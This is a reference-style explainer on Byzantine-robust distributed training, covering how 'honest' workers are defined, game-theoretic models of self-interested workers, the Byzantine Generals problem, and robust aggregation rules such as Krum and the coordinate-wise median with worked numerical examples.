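# Honest Workers as Protocol-Followers in the Analysis of Distributed Training

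## Honest, faulty and self-interested workers

Distributed training builds one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer processes a share of the data and sends its results to a central program, which combines them to improve the model. The computers may be in one company's data centre or belong to strangers who have joined over the internet. Either way, some can break down, and some may have owners who want the training to fail.

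Researchers who study this risk usually sort the computers into two groups. Honest workers follow their instructions even when doing so is against their interests. Adversarial workers may do anything or, in some analyses, pursue a goal of their own. Only the adversarial workers make choices, often even when the analysis uses game theory.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for values that make its errors small. A cost function measures the errors, and its gradient shows how fast the cost rises as each parameter grows. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the cost. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too long, so in practice a computer estimates it from a random sample of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

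In distributed training, a worker (or node) is a machine, or the party running it, that computes part of the job and reports the result. The aggregator is the program or party that combines the reports and updates the model. The protocol is the full set of instructions on what each worker must compute and send, and when.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe training as a series of rounds. In round t the aggregator sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers. Each worker draws a sample of data, computes an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient and sends it back. The aggregator puts the reports through a combining rule F and takes a step of size γₜ:

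xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

If a report fails to arrive, the aggregator in this model uses zero in its place. Even when every worker works correctly, the reports differ because each worker has drawn different examples, but they scatter around the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) describes the plain average as the classical choice of the aggregation function F.

Averaging works well until one report is badly wrong. Suppose a model has a single parameter with a true gradient of 2, and three workers report 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The average is 2.0, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.2. If the third worker instead reports −33.8, the average becomes −10 and the parameter rises by 1.0, five times as far and in the wrong direction.

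The third worker brought the average to exactly −10 by multiplying that target by three and subtracting the other two reports: 3 × (−10) − 1.8 − 2.0 = −33.8. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if the aggregator adds up the reports with any fixed, non-zero weights, a single worker who knows the other reports can make the result equal any vector. A worker who does not know them can still do a lot of harm by reporting a very large number. The aggregator could set the bad worker's weight to zero, but it would first have to find out which worker that was. Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, which would have returned 1.8 here, limit the damage without that knowledge.

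This arithmetic doesn't depend on motive, since a corrupted memory cell could produce −33.8 as easily as a saboteur could. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022) list milder failures, in which a component crashes, leaves some inputs unanswered, or responds too early or too late. In a Byzantine failure, the most general kind, the component behaves arbitrarily, which they note may result from malice or a passing malfunction. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) likewise groups "malicious or faulty" participants together. A Byzantine worker is thus any worker that may deviate from the protocol in any way, through a fault or by design.

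### Loyal generals and traitors

The name and this way of dividing machines come from research on reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how processors can agree on a value even when some of them malfunction and send conflicting information to different parts of the system. It presents the problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan although some of them may be traitors. Lamport later wrote that he used a story to get the problem noticed, having seen the story of the dining philosophers draw more attention to a puzzle than he thought it deserved. His generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that this might offend Albanians.

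The paper defines loyal generals as those who "do what the algorithm says they should" and traitors as those who "may do anything they wish". A solution must ensure that, whatever the traitors do, all loyal generals adopt the same plan and a small number of traitors cannot lead them into a bad one.

This definition concerns only behaviour. The paper does not specify whether a loyal general wants to win the battle or what would induce him to stay out of it. When the paper turns from generals to hardware, "loyal" means nonfaulty. Lamport and colleagues also count a processor as faulty if it works perfectly but its human operator is trying to disrupt the system.

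The problem is hard because the traitors can do anything. Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, and since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 is loyal and heard "retreat", he has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. In general, with unsigned messages, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. With signatures that nobody can forge, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors.

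Training with a central aggregator avoids much of this difficulty. Each worker reports to one place, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that the aggregator itself is reliable, so nobody has to reconcile conflicting accounts of the same order. The division into two kinds of participant carried over, as did the requirement that a few traitors should not be able to cause a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues chose not to define exactly what a bad plan is, but in training the combined report can be judged by its distance from the true gradient.

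The word "honest" seems to have come from cryptography. The 1982 paper uses "loyal" for generals and "nonfaulty" for processors, and as late as 2017 Blanchard and colleagues wrote of "correct" workers. But "honest majority" was already in the subtitle of a 1987 cryptography paper, *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. It covers how parties who do not trust each other can compute a result together without revealing their private inputs. Papers on robust training now mostly use "honest" too.

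### What "honest" can mean

In ordinary speech, an honest person tells the truth and probably means well, so "honest" is an awkward label for a machine that follows a protocol. The word can refer to at least four things, and a worker can do one without doing another: obeying the protocol, telling the truth, computing correctly, and wishing the project well.

Cryptographers have studied parties that follow a protocol without goodwill. In 1987, Goldreich and colleagues defined a passive adversary as a machine that sends exactly the messages its program prescribes but also runs other computations. Their example is someone who respects the majority's opinion in an election, and so does not want to corrupt the count, but wants to find out who voted for whom. Such parties are now usually called "semi-honest", a term Goldreich's later summary applies to those who send messages according to the protocol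 while keeping and sharing all intermediate results. In training, a similar worker might return every gradient on time and secretly sell copies of the model. That worker is honest as long as the protocol covers only what workers compute and send. The distinction greatly affects what one can prove, because the 1987 methods withstand any number of passive adversaries, but malicious ones only if they number fewer than half.

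A worker can also mean well without following the protocol. A volunteer who thinks the training is going too slowly might double every gradient before sending it. She is a Byzantine worker even though she wants the project to succeed. A worker who is told to use a hundred examples per round but uses ten is also Byzantine, even if the worker truthfully discloses this in a note attached to the report.

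A worker with a damaged memory chip may run the right program for a well-meaning owner and still send wrong numbers. It counts as Byzantine because it doesn't send the numbers the protocol requires. A worker whose photographs of cats are labelled "dog" is harder to classify. It does every sum correctly, but its gradient moves the model in the wrong direction. Bouhata and colleagues mention false labels as one way an adversary can produce bad gradients, but a worker might also hold such data without knowing it.

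A worker with mislabelled photographs could count as honest in one paper and faulty in another, because papers differ in what they assume about workers' data. Blanchard and colleagues assume that correct workers all draw their samples in the same way, and they list bias in how data is distributed among machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) allows honest nodes to differ, with an error bound that depends on how much they differ.

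Authors sometimes combine two senses of "honest", following the protocol and reporting truthfully. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), each honest worker "follows the prescribed protocol" and uploads its gradient "truthfully". This causes no problem there because the protocol asks only for the gradient. But if a protocol tells workers to add random noise to their reports to protect the privacy of their data, a worker that follows it sends, by design, something other than its gradient.

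In these analyses, an honest worker is one that follows the protocol regardless of its own gain or loss. Its reports may still contain ordinary noise. The definition does not specify why the worker follows the protocol. The company running the training may own the machine, a contract may bind the machine's owner, or the owner may never have considered doing anything else.

### Players, utilities and equilibria

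Why a worker follows the protocol is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice, for example the owner of a graphics card who has joined a training job. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation that may come up, such as "compute the gradient while electricity is cheap, and otherwise resend last round's gradient". A utility is a number measuring how much a player values an outcome, net of its costs. If the owner earns 5 for a report and spends 2 on electricity, the owner's utility is 3.

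A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Formally, a set of strategies σ is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's utility and (τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) is σ with only player i's strategy replaced by τᵢ.

For example, suppose two workers process the same data, computing costs each of them 2, and the aggregator pays each of them 5 if their reports match. If both compute, each nets 3. A worker who alone sends a string of zeros saves 2 but loses 5, so it is an equilibrium for both to compute. It is also an equilibrium for both to send zeros, because their reports still match and a worker who alone switched to computing would go from 5 to −2. Both workers prefer this second equilibrium because each nets 5 instead of 3.

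Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) gives a stricter condition that rules this out, under which no group of up to k players can change strategies together in a way that makes every member better off. With k = 1, this is the Nash condition. The two workers who compute meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

Often one side has to move before the other. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits to a rule and a follower then responds as best it can. Suppose the aggregator announces that it will check a share p of all reports and pay nothing for a fake. Computing still yields 3, while faking yields 5 × (1 − p) on average. Faking stops paying once p reaches 0.4, so an aggregator that dislikes the expense of checking, but wants real gradients, announces 40% and no more. (This takes for granted that a worker who is indifferent will compute.)

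A rational worker is one that follows the protocol only if no available deviation gives it a higher utility. An honest worker always follows the protocol, so utility plays no part in its behavior. Some models include both kinds alongside Byzantine workers, but most research on distributed systems developed without rational workers.

### Why strategy stayed out of distributed computing

Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell who has worked on both sides, points out that the generals' problem is easy to describe as a game. The nonfaulty generals form one team and play against an adversary whose moves include corrupting a general and, in the Byzantine case, choosing everything that general then sends. He also discusses why researchers on distributed systems did not go on to ask what the adversary wants.

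Halpern's answer depends on the kind of failure. Crashes represent broken hardware and buggy software, so it makes no sense to treat them as strategic. Researchers have also mostly avoided assigning probabilities to failures, because causes such as faulty software are extremely difficult to describe statistically. Halpern grants that it may well be reasonable to treat malicious behaviour as strategic, but nobody knows what numerical payoffs to give an attacker's aims. One attacker may want only to delay a decision, while another may want to cause disagreement. Researchers therefore looked for algorithms that meet their specification whatever the adversary's payoffs are.

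This is a good reason for leaving the attacker's utility blank, but it explains much less about the other team. Halpern's earlier paper, *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, comes closer to explaining that team by noting that in distributed systems the "agents" are processes, and that a systems designer gives them a protocol to run. The paper also discusses a related puzzle, in which two loyal generals must attack together although their messenger may never arrive. Halpern treats them as one team with identical utilities. He writes that one could give them a low payoff for failing to coordinate, a middling one for staying put and a high one for a joint attack, but that this would raise no new issues.

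That describes a data centre well enough, where one company writes the protocol and owns every machine. It fits less well when the machines have separate owners who pay their own electricity bills. Halpern's survey gives the example of file-sharing networks, where users can download whether or not they share anything, and sharing uses bandwidth and risks lawsuits. He cites measurements of one such network, Gnutella, in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Most users behaved as self-interest would suggest, but the rest shared files even though, on a simple account of their incentives, none of them should have.

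## The convention as a game, and the argument for it

Every Gnutella user who shared files could have stopped. In most analyses of distributed training, an honest worker doesn't have that option. The notation of game theory makes this restriction precise.

Suppose a game has n workers. Worker i has a strategy set Sᵢ, which contains every strategy open to it. One of these, πᵢ, is the protocol. The honest-worker convention replaces the strategy set of every honest worker with

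Sᵢ = {πᵢ}

and leaves the strategy sets of adversarial workers as they were. An honest worker now has one strategy, and so nothing to choose, whatever its utility. The worker has become part of the environment in which other players choose, like the speed of the network.

*Permissionless Consensus* (2023), which deals with agreement in networks that anyone can join, expresses the restriction through state diagrams, which specify what a machine does next in every situation. Honest players must have the diagram that the protocol specifies, while Byzantine players may have any diagram. In *Blockchain BFT Protocol for Complete Asynchronous Networks* (2020), honest participants are "completely passive". In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues study the generals' problem with traitors who have preferences and honest players who "simply run the protocol as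 specified". They remark that their game therefore has only one player. Finding a Nash equilibrium then just means finding the adversary's best strategy.

### Three models of the workers

The oldest model assumes a worst-case adversary who controls any set F of at most f workers and chooses their joint strategy τ, while everyone else plays π. The model needs no utility function. It requires the output to be correct for every such F and every τ, so a proof shows that no behaviour by up to f workers can spoil the output. Lamport and colleagues used this model, as did Blanchard and colleagues.

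A rational adversary has a goal, while the honest workers' behavior remains fixed. In the version by Groce and colleagues, the players must agree on 0 or 1, and if all honest players start with the same value, they must end with it. Suppose the adversary likes disagreement best, agreement on 1 next and agreement on 0 least. Each player announces its starting value over a channel that delivers the same message to everyone. If all the announcements match, the players adopt that value, and otherwise they adopt 0. The adversary can't cause disagreement, because everyone hears the same announcements. If the honest players all start with 1, the adversary could announce 0, but that would lead to agreement on 0, which it likes least.

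This protocol is secure even if the adversary controls all players but one, whereas no protocol can withstand a worst-case adversary who controls half of them. The improvement comes entirely from knowing the adversary's preferences. An adversary who preferred 0 to 1 could break the same protocol with a single false announcement.

In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues set up a Stackelberg game between a designer, who publishes a protocol, and an attacker, who then picks the best attack on it. The honest participants run the protocol as written. Garay and colleagues intend the model for "mutually trusting parties willing to follow a protocol" who worry about an outsider. The game of coding, covered in a later section, also has a strategic adversary and honest workers who don't adapt. A designer can use such models to work out whether an attacker with particular aims would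 find it worthwhile to spoil the output.

If all workers are rational, each can still choose any of its strategies, and the analyst has to find out whether they would choose to follow the protocol. *SettleFL* (2026) does this for worker payments in federated learning, a form of distributed training in which each worker's data stays on its own machine. It defines a protocol as incentive compatible if following it maximizes each player's utility when all the others follow it. The aggregator has no reason to tamper with the rewards, because participants would challenge a false record and the aggregator would pay a penalty. The only rational deviation left to a participant is to skip the checking to save its cost.

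Assuming that the other players follow the protocol is harmless as long as the analyst checks every player in turn. McMenamin, Daza and Pontecorvi (2020), in *Achieving State Machine Replication without Honest Players*, object to proofs that check only some players and assume the rest are honest. Their main example is Fruitchains, a blockchain design (a blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together). The argument that players will follow the Fruitchains protocol depends on the rewards being fair, but the rewards are fair only if a majority of players follow the protocol.

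### The argument from the worst case

Most research on robust training uses a worst-case adversary and fixed honest workers. Someone defending that choice against the charge that it ignores incentives could argue as follows:

1. A guarantee that holds whatever f workers do also holds if those workers act selfishly.
2. At most f workers will deviate.
3. Therefore, the motives of the other workers need no model.

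The claim about selfish behaviour is true almost by definition. A worker who fakes gradients to save electricity still sends some sequence of reports, and the worst-case guarantee covers every sequence. Groce and colleagues prove a version of this for the generals' problem. If a protocol is perfectly secure against a worst-case adversary who controls t players, it is also secure against a rational adversary who controls the same number, whatever that adversary's utility.

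Worst-case proofs are also easier to combine. If a worst-case adversary controls fewer than half of the players, one can build an agreement protocol from broadcasts, each of which sends a single player's value to everyone. Groce and colleagues found that the same construction can fail against a rational adversary, which may accept a result it dislikes in one broadcast to get the agreement it wants.

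However, a guarantee covers only what its specification covers. Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, point out that protocols for Byzantine faults ensure agreement but don't stop a participant from steering the agreement towards a value it prefers. The same can happen in training. If three workers compute 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the median is 2.0, but the worker who computed 1.8 can raise the median to 2.2 by reporting 3. The result is still within the range of the other two workers' values, so the guarantee holds even though the selfish worker has moved the model. The claim is therefore sound for the correctness of the output, within the error the proof allows, but not for how the workers fare or which of several correct outputs they get.

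Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, give a further reason to prefer the worst case in systems that anyone can join anonymously. To apply their argument to training, suppose volunteers earn tokens that trade on an exchange, and the protocol is safe as long as nobody acts at a loss. An outsider borrows a large number of tokens, sells them, joins the project and ruins the model. The token's price collapses, and the outsider can buy back the borrowed tokens for a fraction of what they sold for. The attack looks irrational only if the exchange is ignored, because within the project the outsider pays for computing and earns nothing.

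Ford and Böhme conclude that designers of open systems might as well defend against arbitrary behaviour from the start. They make an exception for closed groups whose members know one another's identities and have signed contracts, since the threat of a lawsuit can deter rational members from breaking the rules.

This is a good argument against replacing Byzantine workers with rational ones. But Ford and Böhme state it for any assumption a system relies on about behaviour, and "at most f workers will deviate" is such an assumption. If ruining the model takes f + 1 workers, the outsider has a reason to bring f + 1.

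### Why the limit on deviators is the weak point

A limit on the number of deviating workers is easy to justify for hardware faults. If five machines each break independently in 5% of rounds, three or more break together in about one round in 860. Self-interested deviations are different because they share a cause. If electricity prices rise until one worker has a reason to fake its gradients, every worker with the same costs has the same reason, and the number of deviators could go from none to five in a single round.

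*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) raised this objection about services that run on machines with many different owners, such as one in which students in a dormitory back up one another's files. It says a bound on the number of faults is "not tenable" where all participants might gain from deviating. *BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues) adds that deviating may take no more effort than downloading software from a website.

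Clement and colleagues observe that there is little of interest to prove about a system unless one can assume a fixed, low limit on Byzantine participants. Keeping the worst-case model and counting every selfish worker as Byzantine may break that assumption. Clement and colleagues also note that protocols usually withstand Byzantine participants by giving everyone else extra work, and a selfish participant is unlikely to volunteer for it.

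Selfish deviations that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. In an example from Bei and colleagues, three agents run a protocol meant to survive crashes. They propose the values 1, 2 and 3, spend two rounds passing on every value they have received, and then adopt the smallest. Agent 2 prefers 2 to 1, so it leaves agent 1's proposal out of its message to agent 3. It then adopts 2 if it can tell that agent 1 crashed before reaching agent 3, and otherwise behaves normally. If only agent 2 does this, the agents always agree. Suppose agent 3 also prefers 2 to 1 and uses the same trick. If agent 1 crashes in the second round after reaching agent 2 but not agent 3, agent 2 adopts 1 and agent 3 adopts 2. They disagree even though neither wanted to prevent agreement or knew what the other was doing.

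In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) point out that validators, the computers that approve transactions on some blockchains, can stop forming an honest supermajority without any of them being malicious. This can happen because deviating from the protocol has become more profitable than following it, and a proof that assumed an honest supermajority then guarantees nothing.

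The solution from Avarikioti and colleagues still relies on some participants obeying the protocol. Earlier work had shown that without honest validators, users can't safely accept a transaction based on a certificate alone. In their solution, users therefore pass their certificates on and wait to see whether conflicting ones appear. They also assume that at least one record-keeping computer is honest and always online, though nobody knows which. This assumption is much weaker than an honest supermajority, and easier to defend because the record-keeper has no vote.

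### Five workers and a median

This example is original to this reference. Five workers each report a gradient, a single number, and the aggregator takes the median. The true gradient is 2. A worker can compute its report at a cost of c, or shirk by sending zero at no cost. Each worker values a correct output at b, where b is greater than c. The aggregator pays nobody and can't tell who has shirked.

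The median tolerates two bad reports. If two workers send zero and the others send 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the median is 1.8, which is close enough. If three send zero, the median is zero and the model learns nothing. So the output is correct if at least three workers compute. The table gives each worker's utility for every possible number of shirkers.

| Shirkers | Output | Utility of a computing worker | Utility of a shirker | Who would gain by switching alone |
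|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | b − c | – | any worker |
| 1 | correct | b − c | b | any computing worker |
| 2 | correct | b − c | b | nobody |
| 3 | wrong | −c | 0 | any worker |
| 4 | wrong | −c | 0 | the computing worker |
| 5 | wrong | – | 0 | nobody |

With no shirkers or one, a computing worker can stop and save c without affecting the output. With two, each of the three computing workers is pivotal, meaning the output would fail if that worker stopped. Stopping would save c but lose b, so all three carry on, and the two shirkers have no reason to start. With three or four shirkers, the output won't be correct, so anyone still computing would save c by stopping. With five, a worker who started computing alone would lose c without changing the output. The pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random, therefore have exactly two shirkers or five.

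An equilibrium with two shirkers still produces the correct output, so the shirking can't be seen from outside. But suppose a third worker has a damaged memory cell and reports −33.8. The five reports are now −33.8, 0, 0, 2.0 and 2.2, and their median is zero. The aggregator chose the median so that training would survive two faults, but the two self-interested shirkers already use up that tolerance, so a single hardware fault makes training fail.

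Adding more workers wouldn't help. With 101 workers and a median that tolerates 50 bad reports, the same reasoning implies that either 50 workers shirk or all 101 do. If workers expected faults, fewer might shirk, and a later section covers equilibrium concepts that allow for this.

The workers may also have no way to agree on which two of them shirk, since there are ten possible pairs. If they instead choose at random, each computing with the same probability, then in equilibrium computing and shirking must be equally good for each worker. A worker's computing affects the output only if exactly two of the other four compute, so b times the probability of that must equal c. When c is 0.3b, there are two such equilibria. In the better one, each worker computes about 66% of the time, and the output is wrong in about 22% of rounds even though every machine works perfectly.

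In economics, a discrete public good is one that exists only if enough people contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* shows that it is an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number of people to contribute. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a two-person recycling game, where the pure equilibria are for neither person to contribute or for their contributions to meet the threshold exactly. Meeting the threshold exactly is ideal for an ordinary public good because any further contribution is wasted, but in training the fourth and fifth gradients are the safety margin.

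The closest published parallel comes from blockchains. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2019), in *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains*, model a committee whose members can pay to check a proposed block of transactions and pay again to vote for it. If all the non-Byzantine members obey the protocol, the committee reaches a valid decision whenever there are fewer Byzantine members than votes needed to accept a block. If the non-Byzantine members are rational instead, the same condition allows two equilibria. In one, the committee accepts valid blocks and rejects invalid ones, provided that accepting an invalid block is costly enough. Members check because they are pivotal, like the three computing workers above. In the other equilibrium, the committee never accepts a block.

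So the second step of the argument needs separate support. A company that owns all five machines can provide that support by configuring them to compute, but neither the median nor a proof about the median can.

### What the convention assumes

Cutting an honest worker's strategy set down to the protocol involves five assumptions:

- Obedience does not depend on payoffs. This fails if a worker's graphics card could earn more on another job and its owner resends old gradients to free it up. McMenamin and colleagues argue that honesty on blockchains becomes more expensive, and so less realistic, as the value at stake grows, and they cite evidence that participants in the Ethereum blockchain already profit from deviating.

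- The honest set is fixed. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) distinguishes a static adversary, who must choose its workers before the protocol starts, from an adaptive one, who can choose them along the way. Suppose a protocol picks five of 1,000 workers at random to check a result, and an attacker can take over 100 workers. If it has to choose them in advance, it gets a majority of the five less than 1% of the time. If it can wait for the draw, it can take over all five.

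- Honest workers do not adapt to the aggregator's rule. Suppose the aggregator discards the reports furthest from the median. A hospital with unusual patients may notice that its gradients never count and start shading them towards the middle. The aggregator then sees less disagreement than there really is, and loses what the hospital's data could have taught the model.

- Nobody can bribe honest workers or draw them into collusion. In the five-worker example, a saboteur who runs two of the workers can wreck the output by paying one of the other three slightly more than b − c to shirk. The saboteur may not even need savings. Avarikioti and colleagues show that an adversary on a blockchain can pay bribes out of the rewards its own validators earn. If it supplies a quarter of the signatures on a block, those rewards are enough to keep out transactions worth almost a quarter of the available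 fees, block after block. Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem by classing colluding nodes as Byzantine, but then every recruit counts towards the limit.

- Honest workers stay in the system. Aiyer and colleagues assume instead that rational nodes take part only if they gain on balance, and otherwise refuse. Suppose nine workers report to a median and three of them are Byzantine, which is within its tolerance of four. If electricity prices rise and four honest workers quit, the three Byzantine workers become a majority of the remaining five and can set the median wherever they like.

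## What proofs of robust training require of honest workers

A proof that robust training works has to assume that there are enough honest workers and that their reports agree closely enough for the aggregator to find a good direction among the bad ones. The honest workers' data also defines what the training should achieve.

### What the model should converge to

If all workers draw examples from the same data, training has a single cost function, which stays the same whichever workers turn out to be Byzantine. In federated learning, each worker i has its own data and so its own cost function Qᵢ, which most papers call a loss. One would like to minimize the average of all n cost functions, but a Byzantine worker can report gradients for data that doesn't exist. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore average over the honest workers only:

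Q_H(x) = (1/|H|) · Σ Qᵢ(x), with the sum over all workers i in H

H is the set of honest workers, and its size is |H| = n − f. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm resilient if the parameters it finds have a loss Q_H within some small ε of the minimum, even though the aggregator doesn't know which workers belong to H.

For example, suppose five hospitals train a model with one parameter x, and hospital i has the cost ½(x − aᵢ)², so it prefers x = aᵢ. Four general hospitals have aᵢ = 2 and a children's hospital has aᵢ = 7. Q_H is lowest at the average, 3, if all five are honest, and at 2 if the children's hospital is Byzantine.

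Now suppose that the children's hospital takes part only while it expects a useful model, and that the aggregator uses the median. Four of the five gradients always point towards 2, so the model settles at 2 and the children's hospital leaves. The honest average is now lowest at 2 as well. The median's error, which was 1 at first, has disappeared only because the hospital with the poorly fitting model left.

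Fixing H prevents this because it defines the goal before training starts. If workers can choose whether to take part, the goal can depend on the aggregation rule, and we have to work out who will stay before we can say what the model should converge to.

### Where the proof uses honest behaviour

A simplified convergence proof follows the cost from one round to the next. Let g be the gradient of Q_H at the current parameters, F the combined report, and e = F − g the aggregator's error. Assume that the gradient of Q_H changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the step size γ is at most 1/L. Then

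Q_H(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Q_H(xₜ) − (γ/2) · ‖g‖² + (γ/2) · ‖e‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector g. The cost falls in every round in which the error is shorter than the gradient. Since the cost can't fall below its minimum Q*, adding up T rounds gives

average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2 · (Q_H(x₀) − Q*) / (γT) + average of ‖e‖²

The term with T shrinks as training continues, which leaves the error. Training therefore reaches parameters where the gradient is about as small as the aggregator's typical error. The rest of the proof has to limit that error, and the argument as a whole uses honest workers in four places:

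- The same workers are honest in every round. The rounds add up only if Q_H is the same function each time.
- Honest reports are unbiased, meaning that each worker's reports equal its true gradient on average. If honest workers all lean slightly in one direction, their mean leans with them, however many of them there are.
- Honest reports are independent and have a bounded variance σ², so the mean of |H| reports has a variance of at most σ²/|H|. A worker can reduce its variance by using more examples, which costs more electricity, but the proof treats σ² as given.
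- At least n − f reports are honest, and the aggregation rule returns something close to their mean. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a number κ to express how close. For any n − f of the reports, the squared distance between F and their mean must be at most κ times their variance. Byzantine reports can't raise this limit, but scattered honest reports can.

### Krum and the median

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an early aggregation rule with a proof of this kind. It picks one worker's report and discards the rest.

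Two colluding workers can defeat an obvious rule for choosing a report, which is to take the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest workers report 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4. One Byzantine worker reports 1,000 and another reports 168.35, which is the average of all seven reports. The average minimizes the total squared distance to the reports, so the aggregator picks 168.35.

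Under Krum, the aggregator scores each report by adding up the squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest other reports, then picks the report with the lowest score. With seven workers and f = 2, each report has three such neighbours. The neighbours of 1.9 are 2.0, 1.7 and 2.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of the seven. The report of 168.35 has a score of over 80,000. If both Byzantine workers report 9 instead, each has one neighbour at distance zero, but the other two neighbours are honest and bring the score to about 91.

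Blanchard and colleagues require n > 2f + 2, which ensures that a Byzantine report always has honest neighbours. The proof is easy if Krum selects an honest report. If it selects a Byzantine one, that report's score is no higher than any honest worker's. An honest worker's score is limited because at least one other honest report is not among its neighbours, and that report is at least as far away as all of them. The distance between the selected report and the true gradient therefore depends only on how far apart the honest reports are.

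This guarantees progress only if the typical distance of an honest report from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor η that depends on n and f, is less than the true gradient's length. With 11 workers, two of them Byzantine, η is about 6, so the typical distance must be less than a sixth of that length. Suppose a gradient computed from one example is typically off by three times the true gradient's length. Averaging over 400 examples divides the error by 20, to 0.15 times that length, which is small enough. If the honest workers use only 40 examples to save electricity, the error is 0.47 and the guarantee no longer applies, even though every report is still right on average.

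The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. Suppose the true gradient is (2, −1) and three honest workers report (1.8, −1.0), (2.0, −1.2) and (2.2, −0.8), while two Byzantine workers both report (−40, 30).

1. The aggregator sorts the first entries: −40, −40, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2. The middle one is 1.8.
2. It sorts the second entries: −1.2, −1.0, −0.8, 30, 30. The middle one is −0.8.
3. It combines them into (1.8, −0.8), a vector that no worker sent.

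As long as more than half of the workers are honest, each entry of the median lies between two honest values. How much that helps depends on how close together the honest values are. If the honest workers' first entries had been 0, 2.0 and 4.0, the same attack would have made the median's first entry 0.

Later research found attacks on both rules and ways to improve them. In the attack called "A Little Is Enough", Byzantine workers keep their reports within the ordinary spread of honest ones and still move the result. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring reports, to tolerate any f below n/2. For a similar adaptation of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* proves κ = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 11 workers, κ is about 7.7 if two are Byzantine and 36 if five are. Research on Multi-Krum continues in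 *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

These improvements don't change the assumptions about workers. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns how much weight to give each participant, instead of giving equal weight to all those it trusts. Honest participants are still assumed to send unbiased gradients, while Byzantine ones may send any gradient and any cost. Other things being equal, the server gives less weight to participants that report a high cost. A hospital that wanted more influence would therefore have a reason to understate its cost, but the model allows only Byzantine participants to misreport.

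### When honest workers have different data

In the proof above, the aggregator's error grows with the variance of the honest reports. When workers hold different data, their reports differ even if each worker computes its gradient exactly, so a proof needs a limit on how much they can differ. Earlier work assumed that the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean never exceeds a constant G².

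Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for fitting a straight line. In their example, one worker has the gradient x and the other has the gradient 0, so the average squared difference is x²/4, which grows without limit. They use a looser condition, which lets the workers differ more when the overall gradient is large:

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q_H(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇Q_H(x)‖²

Here ∇Qᵢ(x) is the gradient of Qᵢ, and the sum is again over the honest workers. In the example, ∇Q_H(x) is x/2 and its square is x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

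Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This limit, called the breakdown point, is one half when B = 0, a third when B = 1, and a sixth when B = 2. Out of 100 workers, the tolerance therefore falls from 49 to 33 to 16, and an honest majority is no longer enough when B is 1 or 2. Even below the breakdown point, the worst-case error is at least proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), and more training doesn't remove it. Allouah and colleagues also prove that a robust form of gradient descent matches this bound.

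The five hospitals show why some error must remain. The aggregator receives four gradients that point towards 2 and one that points towards 7. The model should end up at 3 if the children's hospital is honest, and at 2 if it is an attacker imitating a children's hospital. The reports are the same in both cases, so the model will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them, whatever the aggregator does. Lieutenant 1 had the same difficulty with his two contradictory orders.

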